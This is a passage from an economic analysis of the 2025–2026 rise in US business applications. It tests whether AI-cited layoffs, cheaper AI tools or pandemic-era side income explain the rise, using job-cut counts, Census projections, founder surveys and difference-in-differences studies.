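This explanation does not easily account for the timing, because applications were almost level for two and a half years before rising sharply in 2025. A shift that began in 2020 needs some new cause to explain the later rise, and tight household budgets are not an obvious one. Pringle compares the gloom of May 2026 with June 2022, when consumer confidence was about as low, but applications did not rise sharply in 2022. Perhaps people short of money start side businesses only when the tools are cheap enough, in which case AI is also part of the explanation. Ember likewise combines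 two causes, describing a boom that the pandemic "jump-started" and AI "supercharged".

### What the people making the case sell

Cavanah is Registered Agents' vice president of revenue growth and data, and each new company is a potential customer for the firm. Her August article mentions that many founders use a professional service "like Registered Agents Inc." Between March and August 2026, she attributed her employer's filing count first to a tight job market, then to under-employment and rising prices, and then to cheaper technology and changing culture. All of these explanations may be true, but the count can't be used to choose among them because it doesn't include founders' reasons for filing.

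The company also surveys its customers, and in December 2025, 87% said their business was steady or growing. People whose businesses have closed are less likely to remain customers and answer, so this figure probably overstates how well new owners do.

Other sellers make similar arguments. An article in VentureBeat says January's layoffs created a new class of founder, and it promotes a platform that says it handles 2% of the country's LLC formations. .TECH, which sells web addresses, collects stories of founders who succeeded after layoffs. A podcast host at Paychex, which sells payroll services, said "it has never been a better time in history to become an entrepreneur". Qu and Srinivas sell AI tools. Nasdaq earns fees from companies that list on its exchange, so it also benefits from optimism about new firms.

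These companies have little reason to investigate how many filings are shells, duplicates or abandoned plans, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong. Cavanah concedes that some filings are shell companies, but calls the trend "more seed than shell" without giving a figure for either.

### Where the predictions differ

The table sets out what each explanation would lead us to expect if it accounted for most of the recent rise.

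| | Layoffs plus cheap AI | Cheaper AI tools for everyone | Pandemic shift and side income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who files** | People who recently lost a job | People with and without jobs | Mostly people who keep a job |
| **Industries** | Fields that suit the skills of laid-off staff, such as software and marketing | Fields where AI can do much of the work, such as software, finance and consulting | Online retail, personal services, care and other part-time work |
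| **When filings rise** | In the months after layoffs, fading as hiring recovers | As tools improve, even when jobs are plentiful | From 2020 on, with further increases when prices outrun pay |
| **Plans to hire** | Few at first, because founders must replace their own salary | Fewer, even among founders who would once have needed staff | Few, because the business is not the owner's main job |

Industry data can help distinguish the AI explanation from the side-income explanation, but not from the layoff explanation. A Bank of America Institute analysis of Census data, reported by 凤凰网科技, found that applications in the information industry, which includes much of the technology sector, rose by nearly 45% in a year, more than in any other industry. The use of AI tools could explain that increase, but so could job losses, because employment in the industry has fallen about 11% from its 2022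 peak, according to News Times.

The information industry also had the largest fall in the share of applicants who plan to hire. This does not by itself show that AI is replacing first employees, because the share also falls when more people who don't plan to hire file applications. If 100 applicants a month used to file and 20 of them planned to hire, 45 additional applicants with no plans to hire would lower the share from 20% to about 14%, even though nobody had changed their plans. A fall in the number of applicants who plan to hire would be better evidence, though it could also have other causes, such as high interest rates.

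The three explanations differ most clearly in who files. If layoffs drive the rise, an unusually large share of new applicants should have lost a job in the preceding months, whereas most should have been employed if the cause is cheaper tools or side income. The Census count is based on an IRS form that has no question about recent job loss.

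## Whether AI-related layoffs are large enough to explain the rise

Layoffs can explain the rise only if enough people lost their jobs to AI to account for a large part of the extra filings, and only if they lost those jobs before the filings were made.

Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The table compares the monthly AI figures with all announced cuts and the seasonally adjusted count of business applications. The combined AI figure for January and February is the first-half total of 101,743, from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), minus the figures for March through June. September's figure is the difference between the running totals through August and through September.

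| Month of 2026 | AI-cited job cuts | All announced cuts | AI share | Business applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% | 1,023,325 |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% | 493,792 |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% | 506,807 |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% | 528,929 |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% | 535,690 |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% | 575,501 |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% | about 532,000 |
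| September | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% | about 533,600 |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% | 501,609 |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% | Not yet published |

AI was the leading reason cited for job cuts every month from March to July. The peak came in May, when AI was well ahead of economic conditions, at 16,587 cuts (CME Group, 2026). In August AI fell to fourth, behind restructuring, market and economic conditions, and closings (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022*, 2026). Market and economic conditions then led for three straight months, including November, when AI-cited cuts jumped again.

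The October claim was right when it appeared, because AI was still the most-cited reason for the year at the end of September. AI has almost certainly lost that place since. Market and economic conditions accounted for 105,335 cuts through August and 25,107 in November, so another 11,952 across September and October would put them ahead of AI. They were the leading reason in both of those months, when employers announced 87,275 cuts in total. In every other month since March, the leading reason accounted for at least a quarter of all cuts. If that held in September and October, market and economic conditions accounted for at least 21,800 or so, well above the 11,952 required.

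Employers also announced 41% fewer job cuts overall, with 692,510 through November 2026 compared with 1,170,821 in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of that fall reflects the large federal cuts of early 2025, but cuts outside government were also down 15% through August. Business applications therefore rose in a year when announced layoffs fell.

### How many applications the cuts could account for

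Employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts from January to October, and people filed about 5.23 million business applications in those months. If every worker affected by those cuts had filed exactly one application, they would account for 2.3% of the total. Adding November's cuts, but not November's applications, raises the share only to 2.7%.

Comparing the cuts with the increase in applications is fairer, because the layoffs are supposed to explain only the increase. Applications from January to October were about 637,000 higher than in the same months of 2025, and the AI-cited cuts equal 19% of that increase. But employers also cited AI for 48,414 cuts from January to October 2025, according to the running totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). AI-cited cuts therefore grew by about 73,000, which is 11% of the growth in applications.

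Even 11% is an upper limit, because most people who lose a job look for another one. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) has the figures needed to estimate a more realistic rate. Fairlie, an economist at UCLA, uses a monthly federal household survey to find people who did not own a business in one month and were working in their own business the next. In 2025 an average of 360 in every 100,000 adults made that move each month, and about 60 of the 360 had been unemployed. The United States has roughly 180 million adults aged 20 to 64 who don't already own a business, so about 108,000 unemployed people became business owners each month. That is about 1.5% of the roughly 7 million unemployed people each month, or 9% over a six-month job search.

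If 9% of the people laid off this year in cuts for which employers cited AI started a business, they would add about 11,000 applications, less than 2% of the increase. Laid-off software engineers with savings and severance pay may well start businesses more often than the average unemployed person. If the rate were three times as high, at 27%, these layoffs would account for about 5% of the increase.

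Layoffs overall are far more numerous than those attributed to AI. In the week ending 26 September, 197,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, according to *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the US labor market. That is more people than employers cut citing AI in eleven months. If even a few percent of everyone who loses a job starts a business, layoffs overall produce many founders every year. But new claims were close to their lowest level since 1969, and the number of people continuing to claim, 1.7 million, was the lowest since April 2023. Because layoffs are not growing, they can't easily explain the rise in business applications.

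### Whether the timing fits

Monthly business applications and AI-cited job cuts do not move together. Applications kept rising in June and July as AI-cited cuts fell, and they stayed above 500,000 in both September and October, when employers cited AI for only 5,226 cuts.

A delay between the announcement and the filing could explain this. Large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so a worker might file two months or more after the news. With a two-month delay, the match becomes much better. May had the most AI-cited cuts and July the most applications. August had the fewest AI-cited cuts of the six months from March to August, and October had the fewest applications of the six months from May to October. A straight line through the six pairs of months gives:

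applications two months later ≈ 502,000 + 1.9 × AI-cited job cuts

The line fits the data closely, with a correlation of about 0.96, and is probably the best statistical case for the layoff explanation. But it implies that each AI-cited cut produces nearly two applications within about two months, even though some of the announced cuts are to vacant posts and others take effect much later. It also predicts 502,000 applications in a month that follows no AI-cited cuts. Monthly applications averaged about 434,000 in 2024 and 523,000 from January to October 2026, so by this estimate roughly three-quarters of the rise since 2024 would have happened without the cuts.

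The match is also based on only six pairs of months, and trying different delays makes a match easy to find. If the pattern holds, applications should rise from about 504,000 in December to about 542,000 in January 2027, because AI-cited cuts rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. If they don't, the summer's match was probably a coincidence.

Longer delays between layoffs and filings would not explain the rise, because employers attributed too few job cuts to AI in earlier years. Challenger has recorded 214,218 such cuts since it began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. Even if every one of those workers had waited until 2026 to file for a new business, they would account for only a third of this year's increase.

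Layoffs not attributed to AI fit the start of the rise better. In 2025 employers announced 1.2 million job cuts, the most since 2020, and business applications rose from quarter to quarter. Some dismissed federal workers and contractors surely started businesses. Employers cited AI for 54,836 of that year's cuts, under 5%, so if layoffs helped start the rise, most of them were ones that employers did not attribute to AI.

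### AI-washing and hidden AI layoffs

The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI may be too high or too low. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons, which is known as AI-washing, while others may record AI-driven cuts as "restructuring" or "cost-cutting".

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026) shows how hard it is to classify layoffs as AI-related. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger classed those cuts as AI-cited. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, which hospital leaders called misleading. Challenger put those cuts in a separate category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which it uses when a company blames new technology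 and only hints at AI.

That category included 20,219 cuts in 2025, but only 12 through August 2026, all at Montefiore. Employers seem to have started naming AI directly instead of hinting at it, so part of this year's 160% rise probably comes from a change in wording. Together, the two categories included about 75,000 cuts in all of 2025 and 142,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, a rise of about 90%.

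Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that blaming layoffs on AI can please investors but drive away current and prospective staff, and that companies' messaging "has swung from hedging to aggressively citing it". He expects companies to become more careful again as regulation develops, which would hide more of AI's effect. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, sees no sign of mass replacement by AI in the employment figures, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

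Some cuts fall between the two cases. When tech companies led April's layoffs, Andy Challenger said the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work (CME Group, 2026). A programmer laid off to fund data centers has lost a job because of AI spending, even if no AI system can do that job yet.

Uncertainty about which layoffs AI caused doesn't change the arithmetic much. Even if AI had caused all 617,189 job cuts that employers announced from January to October, and every person cut had filed a business application, the total would still fall slightly short of the 637,000 increase in applications. If some employers blamed AI for cuts it didn't cause, a practice called AI-washing, the number of real AI layoffs would be even smaller than the official count. The distinction matters less to laid-off workers, who face the same choice about starting a business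 whatever reason their employer gave.

When job cuts rebounded in November, consumer products companies announced 16,807, more than any other industry, and insurers announced a record 5,711. Procter & Gamble, which cited AI as one of several reasons, intends to cut 20–30% of its jobs in product supply by 2030. Challenger counts all the cuts in such multi-year plans at once, so some of the workers in November's total may keep their jobs until the end of the decade.

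### Weak hiring and fear of losing a job

Even without layoffs, AI might also push people toward self-employment by making jobs harder to find. Hiring was weak in the autumn of 2026. Employers added only 29,000 jobs in September and unemployment edged up to 4.2%, according to CBS News' *Employers across the U.S. added 29,000 jobs in September, short of forecasts*. Employers' announced hiring plans were the lowest for any September since 2011. Andy Challenger attributed this to energy costs, the war in Iran, higher interest rates and health care costs, and didn't mention AI.

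The evidence that AI itself is reducing hiring is still tentative and concerns young workers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) describes research by the AI company Anthropic that found signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. If this were pushing many young people to start businesses, there should be many more young founders. In Fairlie's data, the monthly rate of starting businesses at ages 20 to 34 rose only from 250 per 100,000 in 2024 to 260 in 2025, while the rate at ages 35 to 44 rose from 360 to 430. Fairlie's youngest group is much broader than the one Anthropic studied, so it could hide a rise among recent graduates.

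It is harder to test whether fear of layoffs leads people to start businesses. An accountant who expects to lose her job next year might set up a practice now, while she still has a salary. She would be counted in the applications but not in the layoffs, and no statistic would show that fear led her to apply. Consumer surveys offer an indirect check. In September the share of Americans who said jobs were hard to get reached its highest level in more than five and a half years. If such worries quickly led people to file, applications should have risen that autumn, but they fell by 6% in October. This is only weak evidence against an effect of fear, because people may take longer than a month to act on their worries.

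### What new business owners were doing beforehand

The best available evidence on who starts businesses is Fairlie's report, published in May 2026 by the Kauffman Foundation, which funds entrepreneurship research. It counts people aged 20 to 64 who begin working at least 15 hours a week in a business of their own, whether or not they apply for an employer identification number. Fairlie calls those who were unemployed and looking for work beforehand "necessity entrepreneurs" and everyone else "opportunity entrepreneurs". The opportunity share is the percentage of these new business owners who are opportunity entrepreneurs.

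Multiplying the monthly rate by each group's share shows where changes in the total come from. The last two columns below give the results, which are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| Year | New entrepreneurs per 100,000 adults a month | Opportunity share | Previously unemployed | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 310 | 86.9% | 41 | 269 |
| 2020 | 380 | 69.8% | 115 | 265 |
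| 2022 | 370 | 88.3% | 43 | 327 |
| 2024 | 330 | 82.3% | 58 | 272 |
| 2025 | 360 | 83.3% | 60 | 300 |

When layoffs drove a rise in new founders during the pandemic in 2020, the number who had been unemployed nearly tripled, while the number of other founders hardly changed. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in the Great Recession. The rate for unemployed founders rose from about 62 per 100,000 in 2008 to 89 in 2009, while the rate for everyone else fell slightly.

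In 2025, by contrast, the overall rate of new founders rose by 9%, close to the growth in business applications that year, but almost all of the increase came from people who had not been unemployed. They added about 28 founders per 100,000 adults, while the unemployed added about 2.

The longer trend fits the layoff explanation better. Unemployed founders became about 40% more common between 2022 and 2025, and the opportunity share is still below its 2019 level. But most of that change had happened by 2024, when applications were nearly flat and employers had cited AI for only about 17,000 job cuts in two years.

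Fairlie's method can miss some layoffs. It counts people as opportunity entrepreneurs if they lose a job just after one month's interview and are running a business by the next. It also counts people who live on severance pay and aren't looking for work, like several of the founders in the news stories. The survey evidently picked up the layoffs of 2020, but those workers had little warning and often little severance, so it may miss a larger share of layoffs among well-paid technology staff.

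The survey has more than half a million observations a year, which suggests that its 2025 sample included roughly 1,800 new entrepreneurs, about 300 of them previously unemployed. With so few people, sampling error could hide a moderate rise or fall. The government shutdown also prevented the October 2025 survey, but the results barely changed when Fairlie removed the affected months from earlier years.

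The rate among college graduates rose from 270 per 100,000 in 2024 to 340 in 2025, which would fit either office layoffs or useful AI tools. But the rate also rose among adults who had not finished high school, from 600 to 800, which neither cause obviously explains.

The data end in 2025, before employers announced most of the AI-cited cuts. But most of the recent rise in applications had happened by the end of that year. Unemployed people contributed very little to the growth in new business owners in 2025, so any layoff effect in 2026 would have to be new.

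## Whether AI brings in new founders or helps people who would have started anyway

Some people who tell a survey that they used AI to start a business might have started it anyway. For example, a caterer who had given up on opening her own firm might go ahead because AI can do the bookkeeping she couldn't afford, and her business would not otherwise exist. A tutor who uses AI to open this autumn instead of next spring would give the same survey answer, as would a plumber who asks a chatbot for a slogan and opens on the day he had always planned, though both would have started their businesses without AI.

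People like the tutor can still raise the count for a while. Suppose, as a made-up example, that AI lets half of all founders file two months sooner. About 434,000 applications, one month's worth at the 2024 pace, would then arrive early. That is slightly more than the increase in applications from 2024 to 2025. Once those founders have all sped up, the monthly count would fall back to its old level. Faster starts alone could therefore produce a boom lasting a year or so without adding any new founders.

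### What AI does and does not make cheaper

Terrazas (2026), in *2026 New Business Formation*, reports how new business owners surveyed by the payroll company Gusto used AI. Of those who used it to launch, 75% used it to develop business ideas, 53% for administrative or legal work, and 51% to set up their operations. Technology start-ups use AI somewhat differently. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, searched company blogs, job postings and interviews for evidence of AI use inside start-ups, and found it most often in engineering, marketing and operations, and least often in finance and accounting.

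PYMNTS' profile of Matthew Gallagher is one of the few accounts that give a real launch budget. He started Medvi, an online health company that sells GLP-1 drugs for weight loss, in September 2024 with $20,000 and no staff. Sales in its first full year were $401 million. His budget was about what Angela Lee remembers paying for a website alone in the 1990s. But a licensed clinician still has to prescribe the drugs, and a pharmacy has to supply them.

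Maor Shlomo, an experienced founder, would probably have started another company even without AI, though perhaps with a larger team. Fortune (2026) reports that he had already built a data business with more than 100 employees when he decided to try building a company with no employees. In four months he made Base44, which lets people create software by describing it to a chatbot. The website company Wix bought it for $80 million in June 2025, four months after its launch.

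AI can make software cheaper to build, but starting a business takes other work too. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that a founder with a working prototype may still have to test demand, make the product reliable, obtain approvals and find customers. A chatbot can fill in the form for a restaurant licence, but the owner must still pay the fee and pass the inspection. If the chatbot drafts a bad contract, the owner bears the loss. AI also can't reduce the cost of getting a federal employer identification number, because the IRS issues them for free.

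Most founders also still need money. In Gusto's survey, 78% of new owners needed start-up financing, most commonly from personal savings. AI may help a little by making each start-up cheaper to back. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that venture capital firms moved toward smaller and more frequent investments, which increased the number of new firms. Among investors focused on the industries most affected by AI, first funding rounds shrank by about 12% while the number of investments rose by about 8%, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler, the researchers' business school. Together, these changes imply about 5% less money in total, spread over more companies. This matters for software start-ups but not for most people who file, because they never seek venture capital.

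Far more people want to start a business than actually start one. In a survey for the accounting software company Intuit QuickBooks, a third of US adults said they planned to start a business or side hustle in 2026, and 65% of those aspiring owners expected to use AI, according to KIRO 7's *65% of aspiring US entrepreneurs plan to use AI* (2026). A third of US adults is roughly 90 million people, but the Census Bureau counted only about 5.2 million business applications from January to October. Many respondents said financial fears and a lack of funding were holding them back.

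### What new owners told Gusto

Gusto surveyed 1,051 people who started a business in 2025. Sixty percent had used AI to help launch their business, double the share two years earlier. Half said AI had made the process significantly faster or cheaper, and 3% said they probably would not have started without it.

If those are shares of all new owners, as Terrazas' wording suggests, and nobody gave both answers, the sample divides roughly as follows:

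- 3% are like the caterer, and started because of AI
- 50% are like the tutor, and started faster or more cheaply
- 7% are like the plumber, and used AI without it making much difference
- 40% did not use AI to launch

If Gusto asked only people who had used AI, the first two groups fall to about 2% and 30% of all owners, and the plumber's group rises to about 28%.

Terrazas concludes that AI is making it cheaper and faster to start a business, not creating entrepreneurs who otherwise would not exist. That is a fair reading of the answers, but the 3% of founders who did need AI could still explain much of the growth in applications. Applications averaged about 468,000 a month in 2025, some 46,000 more than in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. If Gusto's founders were typical of applicants, about 14,000 of those monthly applications would not have been filed without AI, which is about 30% of the increase.

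The true effect may well be larger than 3%. Someone who used AI to set up a company in two weeks can't know whether they would have given up in the third month of doing it without AI. The question is also about whether people would have started, not when, so the tutor answers that she would have started anyway, even though AI led her to file in an earlier year. And the answers describe 2025, when AI tools were weaker than they are now.

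Other problems may make the 3% figure too high. Some of those founders might have started without AI by using a template, hiring a freelancer or getting help from a relative. More importantly, Gusto interviewed only people who started a business, so its survey leaves out anyone AI discouraged, such as a copywriter who gave up on going freelance because clients now use chatbots. If there are enough people like her, the net effect could be smaller than 3%, or even negative in some trades.

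Gusto's founders are also probably not typical. Thirteen percent had money from venture capital or angel investors (wealthy individuals who back young companies), up from 8% in 2023. If the same share of the 5.6 million applications in 2025 had such backing, investors would have funded about 730,000 new businesses that year, many times the actual number. If Gusto recruited mainly from its payroll customers, the sample would also include too few one-person businesses, which account for most of the growth in applications.

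Among owners who use AI in their regular operations, 18% had such investors, compared with 9% of other owners. That doesn't show that using AI attracts investment, because software founders would probably use AI with or without investors. In the information sector, which includes much of the software industry, 46% of new firms had such investors.

Generation Z founders were more likely to use AI to launch than Baby Boomers (71% versus 42%), and five times as likely to say they would not have started without it. But Generation Z accounted for only 9% of new businesses, so even a strong effect on them adds little to the total.

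Two of the survey's other findings bear on the October claim. Generation X was the group most likely to name job loss as a reason for starting a business, but only 10% of them did, so the share among all founders must be lower. The most common motive, at 51%, was building financial stability or an asset for the future. Owners who did not plan to add staff in 2026 ranked AI low among their reasons, well behind uncertain demand and costs, and mentioned productivity gains from other technology more often. This is some evidence against Normyle's argument that AI replaces a founder's first employees, although an owner who has never needed a bookkeeper may not think of AI as the reason she isn't hiring one.

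### Growth by industry

If AI brings in new founders, applications should grow fastest in the industries where AI can do most of the work. Citadel Securities made this argument in July 2026. Flight (2026) reported in *AI-merican Exceptionalism* that applications had risen 24% since ChatGPT's release and that the industries most exposed to AI had some of the strongest growth. He argues that AI lowers the "minimum efficient scale", the smallest output at which a firm can keep its average cost low, because a small team can now cover jobs that once required separate hires.

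The 24% matches the Census averages for mid-2022 and 2026. The industry comparison comes from Gallacher (2026), an economist outside the firm. In *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, he compared applications in October 2022 and March 2026 across 19 sectors and scored each sector on how closely AI's abilities match its workers' tasks. Each additional point was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications.

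Combined applications rose by about 38% in the five sectors that score above 1 (finance, professional services, company management, education and information), compared with about 8% in the other fourteen. Professional services, which includes consulting, design and programming, accounted for about two-fifths of the net increase.

The Richmond Fed's figures seem to contradict this, but their baseline is from before the pandemic, so they include the jump of 2020. O'Trakoun compared February 2026 with the average for 2010 to 2019 and found the biggest increase in retail trade, at 43,411 applications a month, followed by professional services at 41,048 and construction at 23,934. Retail has a middling AI exposure score, and AI can't do the physical work of construction. The table splits the growth at October 2022, using O'Trakoun's averages and Gallacher's monthly counts.

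| Sector | AI exposure score | Growth from 2010–19 average to October 2022 | Growth from October 2022 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +43% | +7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | +56% | +46% |
| Information | 1.11 | +55% | +38% |
| Health care | 0.59 | +57% | +32% |
| Retail trade | −0.05 | +109% | +10% |
| Transportation and warehousing | −0.95 | +147% | −10% |
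| Construction | −1.10 | +79% | +7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | −1.12 | +76% | +14% |

Retail and construction rank high in the Richmond Fed's table mainly because of growth before ChatGPT's release. Since then, other sectors have led, and most of them are exposed to AI. The Richmond Fed's figures therefore don't refute Citadel's claim.

The pattern has exceptions. Finance has the highest exposure score but grew by only 7%. The management of companies grew fastest, by 95%, but it is a small sector that consists largely of holding companies, which people often set up for tax or legal reasons. Without that sector, the link in Gallacher's data falls from 15 points of growth to about 10.

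Gallacher's own checks gave mixed results. Across 83 narrower industries, the link between AI exposure and growth appears when larger industries count for more, but not when all count equally. A comparison between states found no significant effect. The hardest problem is remote work, because the sectors most exposed to AI are nearly the same ones in which people can work from home (the correlation is 0.91). When he included both measures in the narrower-industry analysis, the capacity for remote work predicted growth and AI exposure no longer did.

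He replies that work people can do from home is computer work, the kind AI can help with, so separating the two makes little sense. The timing partly supports him. Exposed sectors pulled ahead briefly in early 2023, lost the lead, then pulled ahead again from the spring of 2024, long after the move to remote work. But office workers' job prospects were also changing in those years, and a weak market for programmers would raise applications in the same sectors at the same time.

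Flight also argues that the increase in the number of new businesses makes up for their smaller size. He uses data from Sequoia, a venture capital firm that is Citadel Securities' largest outside shareholder. Start-ups raising their first substantial round of investment had a median of five employees until the first quarter of 2023, when it fell to four. If teams are 20% smaller but there are about 25% more applications, the number of jobs stays roughly the same. Flight calls this a rough approximation. It is very rough, because most applicants never hire anybody, so a venture-backed start-up's headcount is a poor guide to theirs. The fall also came only one quarter after ChatGPT's release, too soon for AI to have reshaped many teams, and Flight notes that interest rates were rising at the time.

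### Studies that compare exposed and less exposed groups

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of AI with a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the exposed group − change in the less exposed group

If new firms rise by 30% in exposed industries and by 10% in the others, the estimate is 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as inflation, but also any effect of AI that both groups share. It also counts a founder who switches from one group to the other as though AI had created a firm in one and destroyed one in the other. The estimate therefore measures the gap between the groups, not the total number of founders that AI added.

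Bena and colleagues provide the most detailed US estimates. They measured exposure to AI using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, then compared industries above and below the median. In a commercial database of US businesses covering 2020 to 2024, the number of new firms rose about 20% more in the exposed industries, which is the result people usually quote. In Census Bureau data on business applications, the difference was only 3.8%.

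The gap may partly arise because the Census data divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, which mix exposed and unexposed industries and so tend to shrink the estimate. The 20% could also be too high if small industries, where a few extra firms make a big percentage difference, count as much as large ones. The 3.8% is more relevant to a claim about filings. If AI had no effect in the less exposed sectors, it raised total applications by less than 3.8%, which is in line with the 3% from Gusto's survey. However, the study's Census data stop in April 2025, before most of the recent rise.

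A University of Chicago dissertation, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), scored industries by how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm. This measure fits the question better than how much AI can help with an industry's ordinary work. Language models produced the scores from business handbooks and case studies, and a survey of 582 new US entrepreneurs served as a check. Firm formation rose by over 10% in industries where AI can help more with startup tasks, mainly where founders need to experiment before they know what will sell. The dissertation found no evidence that AI increases firm formation by filling gaps in founders' skills. An obvious weakness is that the study relied partly on language models to judge where they would be useful. An early version of the project, Marchesi and Tang's *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*,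 found an effect in data ending in the third quarter of 2023, when total US business applications had barely grown.

In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 12 million new firms in China. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometers and compared those with at least one AI patent from 2010 to 2019 with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with patents gained about five more new firms each per quarter. Across 10,183 such cells, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country. Small firms account for the whole increase, and the share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell. This suggests that AI brought in beginners, which fits poorly with the dissertation's finding on skills.

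AI's effect is hard to isolate in China, though. The government dropped its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and business districts with AI patents may have recovered differently from quieter parts of the same city. A new company law took effect in July 2024 and required shareholders to pay in their registered capital within five years. This gave founders a reason to register less capital, and the study uses registered capital to tell small firms from large ones. In slides published by ABFER, an Asian network for finance research, a discussant of the study asked for evidence on survival and sales and wondered whether the boom was a "gold rush for low-hanging fruits".

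*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. Launches rose by 40% from 2022 to 2023. By 2025, launches by individuals had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams, with the biggest shift in fields where teams used to dominate, such as financial software. Much of the growth came from products that their makers never updated after launch. The comparison can't show how many people became founders because of AI, since someone who once needed a partner and now works alone is counted as a solo founder instead of as part of a team. Products on Product Hunt also don't have to be registered businesses.

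None of these estimates alone distinguishes founders whom AI attracted from workers it displaced. To tell them apart, Bena and colleagues looked up founders' careers on LinkedIn. After 2022, founders in fields exposed to AI became more likely to come from fast-growing employers, but no more likely to come from shrinking ones. They were also no more likely than before to take a pay cut when they started their firms.

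This is some of the best evidence against the layoff explanation, but it covers a narrow group. The start-ups in the database are mostly technology companies and date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers could match founders for only about a third of them. A person can also lose a job at a company that is growing overall. Bena and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the technology sector by Bao and colleagues, which found that AI may have pushed displaced workers into starting firms. Fairlie's household survey, which covers all kinds of business and extends a year later, supports the same conclusion as the LinkedIn careers.

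## How many filings become businesses that hire

The U.S. Census Bureau expects few of the people who filed in October 2026 to become employers. From that month's 501,609 applications, it projects 27,867 businesses with a payroll within four quarters:

27,867 ÷ 501,609 ≈ 5.6%

The other 94% include people who will work alone, drop the idea or hire later. The share that become employers rises a little over a longer period. The U.S. Census Bureau projected that 5.8% of February's applications would become employers within four quarters and 7.9% within eight.

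The headline total fell by about 32,000 between September and October, but projected formations fell by only about 500.

### How the share has changed since 2005

Each share in the table is the number of formations in FRED's *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters* divided by the number of applications. The shares up to 2022 use the Bureau's counts of businesses that became employers, and the later ones use its projections. The application totals for 2005 and 2019 come from an older series, so those two shares are approximate.

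| Applications filed in | Applications | New employers within four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2.50 million | 429,768 | 17.2% |
| 2019 | 3.48 million | 280,653 | 8.1% |
| 2021 | 5.41 million | 316,748 | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 5.08 million | 298,078 | 5.9% |
| 2024 | 5.21 million | 289,692 | 5.6% |
| 2025 | 5.62 million | 295,266 | 5.3% |
| January to October 2026 | 5.23 million | 282,324 | 5.4% |

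The 2019 share is close to the usual pre-pandemic rate, which Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Startups and Job Creation in the COVID-19 Economy* (2020) put at 9%. Applicants in 2005 produced far more employers than those in 2025 are expected to, even though they filed fewer than half as many applications. Nearly all of the fall in the share came before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be the main reason so few applicants hire.

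Much of the fall since 2019 comes from a change in who applies. High-propensity applications, which the Census Bureau considers likely to lead to a payroll, made up 38% of the total in 2019 and 28% in the first ten months of 2026. Bureau economists noticed in 2020 that the mix of applications was shifting toward businesses likely to have no employees.

Likely employers also seem to hire slightly less often than they did in 2019. There were 21 new employers for every 100 high-propensity applications in 2019, 17 in 2021 and a projected 19 in 2026. Headd, an economist at the Small Business Administration, found a similar drop in 2021 using a separate count of new firms, and thought delays in hiring might explain part of it.

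### How the projection could go wrong

The U.S. Census Bureau estimates each applicant's chance of hiring with a linear model, in which each answer on the form raises or lowers the probability by a fixed amount. In a made-up example, an application might start at 2%, gain 30 percentage points for giving a first wage date and 5 more for coming from a corporation, for a total of 37%. The Bureau estimates these amounts from past applicants whose payroll records are already available.

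Suppose 1,000 applicants give a wage date and the model projects that 400 of them will hire. If a quarter of those 400 then find that AI can do the work, only 300 will hire, but the projection will stay at 400 because the forms are the same. The projection is more accurate for a founder who already knows she won't hire, because she leaves the wage date blank. It could also be too low if AI helps some solo founders grow so fast that they hire when they had not planned to.

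The Bureau adds roughly a year of actual counts at each annual update. At that pace, it will report in about early 2030 how many of October 2026's applicants hired employees.

Projections can also change a lot before then. In January 2026, FRED showed a projection of 30,438 for December 2025. By November, that projection had fallen 13% to 26,395. The Bureau doesn't publish a margin of error.

### More likely employers, fewer planned payrolls

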